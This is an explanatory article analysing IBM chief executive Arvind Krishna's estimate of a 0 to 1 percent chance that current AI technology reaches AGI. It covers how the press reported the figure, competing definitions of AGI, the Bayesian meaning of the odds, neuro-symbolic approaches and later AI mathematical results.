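# Arvind Krishna's estimate of a 0 to 1 percent chance that current AI technology reaches AGI

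## What Krishna said and how it was reported

Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, put the odds that existing AI technology will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0 to 1 percent in an episode of *Decoder* released on 1 December 2025. Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge, hosts the podcast. The Verge published the episode as *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna says there is no AI bubble after all* (2025) and an edited transcript as *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*. In the same answer, Krishna doubted that technology companies would recoup the trillions of dollars they were committing to data centers, partly in the hope of building AGI first.

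AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and Krishna did not give one in the interview. He mainly had in mind large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools such as a web browser.

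Krishna joined IBM in 1990. He ran its research division and its cloud business and played a key part in its purchase of the software company Red Hat before he became chief executive in April 2020, according to AIwire's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on the Good, Bad, and Ugly of AI* (2025). Semafor's *Arvind Krishna, IBM CEO, on Big Bets, AI, and Quantum* (2026) describes him as the first technologist to lead the company in its 115 years. IBM sells to businesses and, by Krishna's account, has had almost no consumer products for 30 years. He told Patel that he would not try to compete with Google on a consumer chatbot. Most people outside the industry who associate IBM with AI remember Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Krishna conceded on the podcast that IBM had been wrong to sell Watson as a single block that customers could not take apart, and that it had pushed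 Watson into healthcare too early.

### The exchange on Decoder

Krishna raised the limits of LLMs early in the conversation, while explaining why they had displaced the neural networks of the 2010s, which needed people to label large amounts of data for each task. He said LLMs were a hundred times better than what came before, but he did not think they were the final advance, and he promised to return to the point.

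Patel returned to the subject after Krishna described how IBM judges its long-term bet on quantum computing. Krishna gave a 20 to 30 percent chance of something remarkable in about three and a half years, which he called low odds, and a much better chance by the fifth year. Patel thought this sober and contrasted it with the AI companies, whose spending seemed to him to depend on somebody reaching AGI. He cited the new agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which some terms depend on OpenAI declaring that it has built AGI. (Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI models that an independent panel has verified, Fortune (2025) reported.) Patel said that two of the richest companies in the world had written a term that no one can define into a contract, and he asked Krishna to explain the difference between their approach and IBM's.

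Krishna first said that Microsoft has the cash to invest, while OpenAI is a classic Silicon Valley startup that may or may not succeed. Patel then asked whether sales to businesses could justify the outlay, since "absent AGI, this spend might not be worth it." Krishna calculated that the data centers companies had announced would require $8 trillion at current costs, and he saw no way for the companies to earn a return on that. Asked whether he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Krishna said that Altman's side was acting on the belief that one company would end up with the entire market. He understood this belief but did not share it.

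Krishna then moved from the money to the technology, without a question from Patel. He gave "really low odds", on the order of "0 to 1 percent", that "the current set of known technologies gets us to AGI." The edited transcript and the audio agree on these words. He added, "That's my bigger gap," meaning that the technical doubt weighed more with him than the financial one, although most of the coverage put the financial doubt first.

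Krishna immediately added that current AI is "incredibly useful for enterprise" and will unlock trillions of dollars of productivity there. But he said AGI will need more than "the current LLM path." He suggested that the missing part is the kind of knowledge people have spent thousands of years discovering. Even if someone finds a way to fuse that knowledge with LLMs, he said, he would go no higher than maybe on AGI.

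Patel did not challenge any of this. He said he had been about to ask the same question and was on the same path. His own reasons were that scaling, which means improving a model by giving it more computing power, data and parameters, might run into limits, and that there might not be enough data to continue it. "I don't think LLMs can do it," he concluded. Patel did not ask how Krishna had arrived at his estimate, what he would accept as AGI, or whether he had a deadline in mind.

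Krishna asked what technology the industry might have to turn to next. He expected LLMs to remain in use alongside it, much as simpler machine learning has remained in household thermostats. He called LLMs "statistical in nature" and wondered where the deterministic part would come from, meaning a component that gives the same rule-governed answer every time. He suspected that another breakthrough on the scale of the LLM was out there but admitted that he could not name it, just as nobody in 2016 could have predicted the technology that grew out of a 2017 research paper. He thought the search belonged in universities, and friends at MIT, Illinois and Chicago had told him that the work was going on without much publicity.

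The last part of Krishna's answer drew far less attention than the percentage, and it limits what the percentage can mean. His estimate covered only the chance that current technology reaches AGI. He expects AGI to require a further invention and thinks such inventions arrive without warning, so he did not say that AGI is a long way off.

### When he made the estimate

The interview was recorded about a month before it was published. Patel remarks that OpenAI converted to a for-profit company "just this week", and the chair of OpenAI's board announced on 28 October 2025 that this restructuring was complete (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Other remarks fit the same week. Patel mentions that Apple has just reported its quarterly earnings and that Amazon, UPS and Accenture have all cut jobs. In the audio, Krishna says that Google reported 650 million users for its chatbot "yesterday",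 a word the editors cut from the written version. Patel and Krishna therefore most likely spoke between 28 October and the end of that week.

The one-month correction to the interview's date matters because "current" in Krishna's estimate and "today's costs" in his data center calculation both refer to the end of October 2025. Anyone who repeats the 0 to 1 percent figure in December 2026 is repeating a judgment on the technology of more than a year earlier.

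### His other statements

In the preceding months, Krishna had also been enthusiastic about AI in business but doubtful about its more dramatic prospects. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with cheap and capable models, he argued in a commentary for Fortune (2025) that a technology transforms the world only once it becomes affordable and accessible. He advised businesses to adopt open, efficient models that suit their needs.

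In May he spent an hour answering analysts' questions at Think, IBM's annual conference, and AIwire published his answers. He predicted that managers would one day oversee ten digital workers for every human worker, and that AI would improve the speed and cost of innovation by 30 to 60 percent within about two years. He expected there to be perhaps a dozen very large models on the market, each costing between $1 billion and $30 billion to build, and many thousands of small ones that companies would train for a single field.

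Krishna made two remarks in that session that bear on AGI. He called the idea of AI becoming autonomous and taking over, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, "ludicrous". He also said he did not think that AI would, in the next ten years, match a good salesperson's ability to understand what motivates a particular person, what the incentives are inside a particular client, and where the gaps lie today. Unlike the Decoder estimate, this forecast has a time frame, but it covers only one human skill and he attached no probability to it. Still, a system that lacked this skill would fall short of many definitions of AGI. Under a strict definition, his remark in May 2025 already implied that he expected no AGI before the mid-2030s.

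After the podcast, Krishna spoke mostly about the adoption and price of AI. His written answers to a trade magazine's survey of chief executives for 2026 appeared as CRN Asia's *IBM CEO on how AI will ‘surpass the boldest expectations’*. The phrase in the title refers to the coming decade. It is consistent with his low odds of AGI, because his boldest expectations concern what companies will do with AI, and he had told Patel that current systems were enough for that. In June 2026, in Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he predicted that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on, would become commodities. He also expected the price of using them to rise steeply, because their makers have to justify the capital they have spent. In November 2026, he argued in Fortune, in *IBM CEO* (2026), that rationing AI is a slow way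 for a company to lose.

### The coverage

The podcast's title referred to an AI bubble, but when Patel asked Krishna whether there was one, he answered "No." Krishna said that some of the capital, especially the borrowed part, would not be recouped, but that two or three competitors out of ten would make a great deal of money. Much of the press relied on a gloomier passage later in the interview, in which he added up the commitments of everyone chasing AGI and said that the total could not earn a return. Two days after the podcast's publication, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon*, reported in Fortune that Krishna saw no prospect of a profit for the big cloud companies at their current rate of spending. Krishna had not named Google or Amazon in his calculation, and his claim about the total leaves room for individual winners. Quiroz-Gutierrez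 mentioned neither the winners Krishna had predicted nor his denial of a bubble.

The article's account of the odds was close to what Krishna said. Quiroz-Gutierrez gave them as "at most a 1% chance" with "our current technology", and quoted Krishna's praise for AI in business. He also added a definition of AGI, which Krishna had not given, as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence. The definition is reasonable, but Krishna gave no indication in the interview of whether he would accept it.

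Prickett Morgan (2025), in *IBM’s CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, reported the 0 to 1 percent estimate accurately for The Four Hundred, a newsletter for users of IBM systems. But the article's headline ends "But It Will Not Be AGI", which rules out an outcome that Krishna had given very long odds. Williams, in *IBM’s Krishna*, for the electronics site eeNews Europe, used a more accurate headline, which gives "Near Zero" odds of AGI "from Today's Tech". The opening sentence of that article adds that Krishna insisted there is no bubble.

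Reporters rendered the phrase "known technologies" less accurately. It became "AI technologies" in Prickett Morgan's article, "our current technology" in Fortune and "current tech" in the headline of Business Today's *‘$1.5 trillion bets’: IBM CEO sounds alarm on AI spending* (2025). Each version is a little narrower or vaguer than the original, because researchers may know of a technique for years before it appears in a product. Krishna is partly responsible, since he himself switched from "known technologies" to "the current LLM path" within a few sentences, and a reporter with room for one line could hardly keep both.

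Business Today, an Indian magazine, also made Krishna sound more alarmed than he had in the interview. It described an alarm and a "stark warning" that the pursuit of AGI could take even ambitious companies into dangerously expensive territory. In the interview, Krishna sounded fairly unconcerned. "I think it's fine," he said of the companies chasing AGI. He said some would make money and some would lose it, and the infrastructure would be useful either way.

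Krishna called LLMs robust, and he thought AI was likely to displace up to 10 percent of American jobs within a couple of years. He complained that LLMs work by statistics and that something deterministic is missing. He did not say that they lack real intelligence, though it is easy to read that view into such a low estimate.

The estimate also cannot support the claim that machines won't take over any time soon. Krishna does reject the fear of a takeover, but he did so in his Skynet remark at the Think conference, six months before he gave Patel any odds. The 0 to 1 percent figure covers only current technology, not how soon a new technology might reach AGI. Nor does it measure whether people could control AI. A machine could match people at most intellectual work and still do as its owners wish, and a much narrower one could do serious damage without their direction.

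## What "known technologies", "AGI" and "0 to 1 percent" mean

### Known technologies

Krishna's estimate covers "the current set of known technologies", but he did not list what the set includes. It could mean only a neural network that predicts text, or it could mean every technique that researchers had described by the end of October 2025, in any combination. His claim is easy to defend on the narrow reading but bold on the wide one. Most AI systems that people use fall between the two.

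Reinforcement learning is the easiest addition to accept. Developers give an LLM problems, score its attempts, and adjust it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. OpenAI used this method for its first reasoning models in 2024, so it was already in commercial use when Krishna gave his estimate. If he left it out, the estimate was already out of date. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten mental abilities worth ten points each. For reasoning about unfamiliar problems, GPT-4, from 2023, got no points, while GPT-5, which can reason at length before it answers, got seven.

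An LLM that hands part of a problem to another program is a harder case. It can pass a sum to a calculator, or submit a proof to a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step by fixed rules. The LLM's own work remains statistical, but the result it gets back is deterministic. Krishna asked in the interview where the deterministic piece would come from. Calculators and proof checkers, which are older than LLMs, supply it for arithmetic and formal proof, but not for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, where no program can check each step.

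The software around a model can also change what it appears able to do. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an AI system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If "the current LLM path" means the model alone, Krishna's estimate applies to something much weaker than the systems companies sell.

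An LLM that looks facts up in a database raises a different difficulty, because it resembles what Krishna said was missing. It searches a store of documents and writes its answer from what it finds, which is one way of fusing knowledge with an LLM. If Krishna accepted this as fusion, the missing piece would already have been available, and by his own account his odds should have been "maybe". He presumably wants something more thorough. Hendrycks and colleagues give him some support by calling database lookup a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness elsewhere. In their view, it makes up for the model's unreliable access to what it learned in training and hides its lack of a memory that grows with experience.

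The boundary matters most if LLMs help to invent their own successor. AGI would then require a new technology, as Krishna said, but the current technology would have helped to invent it. His phrase "gets us to AGI" may or may not cover this route. He told Patel that the search for the next technology belonged in universities, which suggests he was not thinking of LLMs as the inventors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over this kind of research soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026), the group predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would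 beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

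These forecasters have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly in August, before the large revision in November. They wrote the November revision quickly and warned that it might contain modeling errors, so relying on its exact year would be unwise. Even if the forecast is wrong in its details, Krishna's estimate would still be too low if there is more than a 1 percent chance that LLMs will do much of the inventing and that he would count this as reaching AGI with current technology.

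Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "recursive AI", which they define as AI that can carry out all AI research and development without people. They note that recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI. It might therefore lack several ordinary human abilities and still build a system that has them.

Some researchers who expect AGI fairly soon agree with Krishna that a piece is missing. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published about a week before Patel recorded the interview, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted AI advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the transformer, the design behind LLMs. They concluded that AGI needed ordinary engineering plus one standard breakthrough, in continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Read strictly, this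 means the technologies known in October 2025 would fall short. Yet Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent on that paper's scale by the end of 2028, and 80 percent by the end of 2030. Their larger disagreement with Krishna is over the size of the missing piece, which he compared to the invention of the LLM itself.

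### AGI

Krishna did not define AGI on the podcast, but he had described it in March 2025 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. He envisioned AI that would "have all knowledge, be completely reliable" and answer questions that no one can answer today, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Tech pioneers predict future breakthroughs in AI and quantum computing*. He expected AI and quantum computing to achieve this together. In the same talk, he argued that current AI would not lead to AGI, according to IBM Research's *AI and quantum computing* (2025), so he had held this view for at least seven months before giving his estimate on the podcast.

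No human meets this standard. The best doctors and engineers make mistakes, and nobody has all knowledge. Complete reliability is especially hard for a statistical system, because it can become more accurate without ever reaching certainty. The description also makes quantum computing part of the route to AGI, which nearly rules out current AI technology by definition. AI seems closest to satisfying the part about unanswered questions. The AGI Society notes, for instance, that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution, generated by an internal model, to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

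OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." A system could make errors and still qualify if people make more of them or work more slowly, and because the definition requires only "most" work, it could also fail at some tasks. But the definition leaves unclear whether "work" includes physical work. Krishna mentioned to Patel that 60 percent of American workers are in frontline jobs such as construction and warehousing. If those jobs count in proportion to the people who do them, no LLM can qualify without a robot body, while the definition is far easier to meet if only office work counts.

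Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a testable definition of AGI. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", leaving out physical skill and economic value. They score ten abilities drawn from a long-established theory of human intelligence, and each counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 percent and still forget everything between sessions. In August 2026, their website for the definition still listed only these two models, so there is no official score for any model released after Krishna's estimate.

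Krishna's estimate is easiest to defend under the description of AGI he gave at SXSW. It is hardest to defend under OpenAI's definition restricted to office work, which doesn't require perfection, or a humanlike memory if the system can do the job without one. The scored definition falls between the two, and how defensible the estimate is under it depends mostly on whether a solution to the memory problem would count as a new technology.

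After the later release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. Independent researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objected that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization.

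Huxiu's article also shows how much the verdict depends on the reliability required. Astra could complete 12-hour tasks on its own at a success rate of 50 percent, but only 70-minute tasks at 80 percent. The first figure may satisfy someone who checks the AI's work. Krishna asked for complete reliability, and Astra fell far short of that. Even if Brockman and Huang were right, they would not have refuted Krishna until someone showed that Astra needed no technique invented after October 2025. Outsiders can hardly check this, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models.

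### 0 to 1 percent

Krishna didn't state a date or a model for his AGI odds, though a few minutes earlier he had given Patel odds on quantum computing that rose year by year. Leaving out the deadline makes the AGI claim stronger, because if the chance that current technology ever reaches AGI is at most 1 percent, the chance that it does so by 2030 or by 2100 can't be higher. Without a deadline, the passage of time alone also can't prove him wrong.

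The two ends of his range are further apart than they look, because new evidence would affect them differently. Under Bayes' rule, you update a probability by converting it to odds, then multiplying the odds by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. A probability of 1 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Suppose AI does something that is ten times as likely if current technology can reach AGI as if it cannot. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. Evidence that is a hundred times as likely would make the odds 100 to 99, or about even.

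| Starting probability | After evidence 10 times likelier if Krishna is wrong | After evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

No evidence can change the mind of someone who assigns a probability of exactly zero. Krishna probably did not mean zero literally, since he said he was "not convinced" before giving a number. His estimate makes more sense as about 1 percent, loosely held. On that reading, he should be prepared to change his mind quite quickly, because two independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more likely if current technology will reach AGI than if it will not, would raise 1 percent to about 50 percent.

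Krishna's estimate is compatible with high overall odds of AGI, which are the sum of the chance of reaching it with known technologies and the chance of reaching it with new ones. Someone could accept both Khoja's 50 percent for 2028 and Krishna's 1 percent, as long as new technology accounted for at least 49 of the 50 points. This combination is more plausible because Khoja believes one breakthrough is still missing.

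Krishna's supporters can cite a survey that accompanied AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Asked whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds were academics and 53 percent were in North America, according to The Decoder, while 19 percent worked in companies, according to van der Weij's summary. A group of 24 researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

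This is weaker support than it seems, because a respondent could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still think that known techniques might succeed in some new combination. Fortune (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the narrower claim that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI.

Respondents also answered in words, and "unlikely" can describe anything up to nearly even odds. If the 76 percent meant a 10 percent chance on average, and the others 50 percent, the average for the whole group would be about 20 percent. Even if the 76 percent all meant zero, an average of 5 percent among the others would put the group's average above 1 percent. The survey shows that Krishna was on the majority side in early 2025, but it doesn't support a figure as low as his. It also predates most of the evidence a respondent would now consider.

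### A forecast with a deadline

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI might be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Krishna disagreed at SXSW. The American Bazaar reported that he expected "more like 20-30%", because for every simple use there was an equally complicated one where AI would write none of the code.

Amodei's deadline passed in September 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that scores public predictions, marks his forecast as missed. Krishna's number looks reasonable for the same period, at least at his own company. He told Patel that 6,000 IBM developers had become 45 percent more productive within four months of adopting an in-house AI tool. If all of the extra output was AI-written code, the AI wrote 31 percent of the total (45 parts in 145). This conversion is rough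 because productivity covers more than the amount of code.

Krishna set no date for his estimate of the share of code that AI would write, but by December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. He was right that Amodei's schedule was too fast. But he had also attributed the low share to the difficulty of the work, and the models went on to do much of that work. His estimate for AGI depends entirely on the same kind of judgment about what the technology can ever do.

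## The argument that language models lack knowledge

Krishna gave Patel his technical reasons in scattered remarks. Taken together, the remarks in The Verge's transcript amount to this argument:

1. LLMs are statistical, and they learn from words.
2. Words may not be the only way to create knowledge.
3. AGI needs a deterministic part that holds established, or "hard", knowledge.
4. No known technology supplies that part.

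An LLM is already trained on a large share of what people have discovered, so Krishna probably means that the model stores facts in the wrong form, not that it never encountered them. Training spreads the contents of a chemistry textbook across billions of numbers, mixed with everything else in the training data, and the model cannot look up a page to confirm what it contains.

At SXSW, Krishna had made a different complaint, that AI learns from "already produced knowledge" and does not try to figure out what comes next, according to Quartz. He hoped quantum computers would address this by showing how nature behaves at the subatomic level. IBM Research described his idea as future AI systems using information from quantum systems that is not part of existing knowledge. Giving an LLM every established fact would not by itself help it discover new ones. A quantum computer might supply new facts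 about molecules, but it could not serve as the deterministic part because its results are probabilistic.

The argument also requires more certainty than Krishna expressed. He said only that he was "not sure" words were the sole way to create knowledge, but his conclusion depends on words not being enough. Suppose he were 90 percent sure of each of three claims: that words are not enough, that AGI needs a deterministic store of knowledge, and that nothing known can supply it. If the claims were independent, he could be only 73 percent sure of all three. To be 99 percent sure of all three, he would have to be about 99.7 percent sure of each. He may have had other grounds for his estimate, but he did not give them to Patel.

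Yann LeCun has made a more detailed case against relying on text. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he argued that a four-year-old who has been awake for only about 16,000 hours has taken in as much data through sight as the biggest LLM has through text. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026, after leaving Meta to found his own company, he said current systems cannot build a "world model" that predicts what will happen next and connects cause and effect. LeCun shares Krishna's doubt about LLMs, but a model of how the physical world behaves is different from the store of established knowledge that Krishna described.

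Few people answered Krishna on this point. The Hacker News thread *IBM CEO says there is 'no way' spending on AI data centers*, a December 2025 discussion among programmers, was nearly all about money and IBM's record. One commenter took up the idea of fusing hard knowledge with LLMs, but only to ask how anyone would profit from AGI once everybody had it. No head of an AI laboratory seems to have replied to Krishna by name. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, apparently did not either.

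Marcus's position is nonetheless close to Krishna's. The same week as the podcast, he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). His remedy is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or stored facts. Krishna mentioned the term to Patel but said he meant knowledge in a broader sense.

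### Ways to fuse knowledge with an LLM

Belle and Marcus call neuro-symbolic AI a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), and "fusing" could mean several things. The loosest connection is to give the LLM passages found by a document search. Someone can then check the facts against their source, but the LLM still writes the answer and may misread the passage.

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "Chicago – is in – Illinois". The LLM translates the question into a query. The database then returns the same matching links every time, and it can return only facts that someone entered.

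The LLM can also translate the problem into formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that works out the answer by applying fixed rules of logic or arithmetic. In the most closely integrated systems, developers build the logic into the network or penalize the network during training for breaking a rule. Belle and Marcus warn that a network trained with such penalties may still break the rule afterwards.

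A small puzzle shows what a solver adds. Ana, Ben and Cleo each work a different shift: morning, afternoon or night. Ana does not work mornings, and Ben works later than Ana. Who works mornings?

An LLM on its own produces the answer one word at a time, choosing each word according to its probability given the text so far. It may write out its reasoning first, and a current model's answer would almost certainly be Cleo. But with 40 workers and 100 conditions, it could make a mistake at one step and base all the later steps on it.

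An LLM paired with a solver numbers the shifts 1 to 3 and writes the conditions as formulas: *a*, *b* and *c* are all different, *a* ≠ 1, and *b* > *a*. The solver rejects five of the six possible assignments and keeps *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *c* = 1, which the LLM translates back into "Cleo works mornings." The solver gives the same result every time and can handle the 40 workers by the same rules.

But the solver cannot check whether the formulas match the puzzle. If the LLM mistakenly writes *c* > *a* instead of *b* > *a*, the solver will prove with equal certainty that Ben works mornings. Belle and Marcus acknowledge this weakness, citing tests from 2023 in which LLMs often lacked the common sense to turn a word problem into the right calculation. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the LLM still does the translation statistically.

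Determinism matters less than Krishna's question about "the deterministic piece" implies. A developer can make an LLM close to deterministic by having it always choose the likeliest next word, but it will then repeat its mistakes too. Users need a low error rate, which engineers can often achieve with imperfect parts. In *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*, an interview for TIME (Perrigo, 2025), Krishna himself said that ordinary computers also make errors "at the very fundamental level", but correct them, so nobody sees them.

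The same idea can work for LLMs. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three attempts will be right 97 percent of the time. In practice, a model tends to misread the same question in the same way, so repeating the question improves accuracy by less than this. An outside check, such as a calculator or a test of the finished code, usually helps more.

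### IBM's neuro-symbolic systems

IBM had worked for years on combining the two approaches. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) presented a system that answers questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Gan worked at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which helped fund the research.

One question is whether the red object to the left of a green cube has the same shape as a purple matte object. A neural network finds the objects in the picture and represents each one as numbers. Another network translates the question into a short program: find the green cube, look to its left, keep the red object, find the purple matte one, compare their shapes. A set of fixed functions then runs the program and returns "no" with a probability of 0.98. The functions are deterministic, but the answer has a probability because they work on the neural network's estimates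 of color and shape.

Mao and colleagues compared the system with two neural models, MAC and TbD, and trained each on either all the available pictures or a tenth of them.

| System | Accuracy with all training pictures | With 10 percent of them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2 percent | 98.9 percent |
| MAC | 98.9 percent | 67.3 percent |
| TbD | 99.1 percent | 54.2 percent |

The built-in structure greatly reduced the amount of data the system needed, but it made almost no difference once data was plentiful. The researchers also had to write the list of possible operations by hand, and on real photographs the system only matched competing systems.

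IBM researchers came even closer to what Krishna later asked for. *Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in which each neuron represents a statement or a logical connective such as AND. Truth values run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the simplest version, the AND of two statements with truth values *x* and *y* is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), so two true statements give 1, a false statement makes the result 0, and values of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. Each neuron keeps a lower and an upper bound on its truth value, so the network can leave a statement unknown. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the facts contradict each other.

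Reasoning in this network is deterministic and finishes in a finite number of steps. But someone has to supply the formulas or the data to learn them from. Belle and Marcus say that almost every application lacks complete formal knowledge, and they count this among the problems that held back logic-based AI from the beginning.

Neither system displaced LLMs. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) returned to the Concept Learner's approach, and IBM Research's *Neuro-symbolic AI* page lists papers up to 2025. One obstacle to wider use was the expertise required. Runtime's *Old meets new* quotes the complaint that automated reasoning tools suit critical work but a company needs "five genius PhDs" to look after them.

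The approach spread mostly as tools attached to LLMs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, pairs a language model with a symbolic engine to prove geometry theorems. Marcus argued in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) that the big AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods, including in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while saying publicly that scaling would be enough. Belle and Marcus leave open whether an LLM that runs Python code is neuro-symbolic in the same sense as one that calls a logic solver.

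### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection to building knowledge into AI comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, made progress for a while, and then lost to search and learning, two general methods that could use more computing power. One of his examples was the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 through massive search.

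Perrigo suggested to Krishna a version of the lesson, that AI systems do better as generalists than as specialists. Krishna politely disagreed. He said a general model might do if an answer only had to be 90 percent accurate, but a model controlling a blast furnace has to be right 100 percent of the time. He said it should have some idea of time-series analysis, the study of measurements that change over time, "baked into it", rather than be a generalist that had somehow found its answer by way of *Moby Dick*.

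This is a weak reason to doubt that LLMs can lead to AGI, though it is a good reason to buy a specialized furnace controller. Engineers also rely on a controller, rather than general intuition, to run a furnace. An AI that could design, test and monitor the controller as they do would not need to be the controller itself. Krishna also expected the small models to use the big ones "for teaching", so the specialized models would still depend on general ones.

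He gave a stronger example in the question-and-answer session that AIwire published. He said little data exists for a problem like pipeline corrosion, which favors a small model. Scarce data also favors built-in knowledge. The Concept Learner led by more than 30 points with a tenth of the pictures, but its lead shrank to a fraction of a point with all of them, much as Sutton would have predicted. So the dispute depends partly on whether data will remain scarce for the abilities LLMs still lack.

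Sutton's lesson is mainly an argument against knowledge that people write in by hand. It does not count against every neuro-symbolic system, because a solver is a general search method that can use more computing power. Krishna seems to have meant something closer to hand-coded knowledge.

Belle and Marcus reject the idea that scaling is all AI needs. They argue that it is difficult to see how anything other than a neuro-symbolic approach could deal rigorously with correctness. They say this approach is probably necessary but "not sufficient on its own", which is close to Krishna's "maybe". But the studies of LLM reasoning they rely on date from 2025 or earlier, and AI has since produced evidence that is much harder to explain away.

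### New mathematics

In November 2026, mathematicians obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported a score of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but the answers to test questions are already known, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was an unsolved problem.

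Two more results followed in early December. Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. The paper constructs a transformation that does not. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

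These results refute the general form of Krishna's claim at SXSW, because models that had learned from existing knowledge worked out things that no one knew.

An internal model found the argument that settled the invariant subspace problem, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). A defender of Krishna could reply that the credit belongs to the proof checkers, which are deterministic, but they only verified the counterexample after the model had found it.

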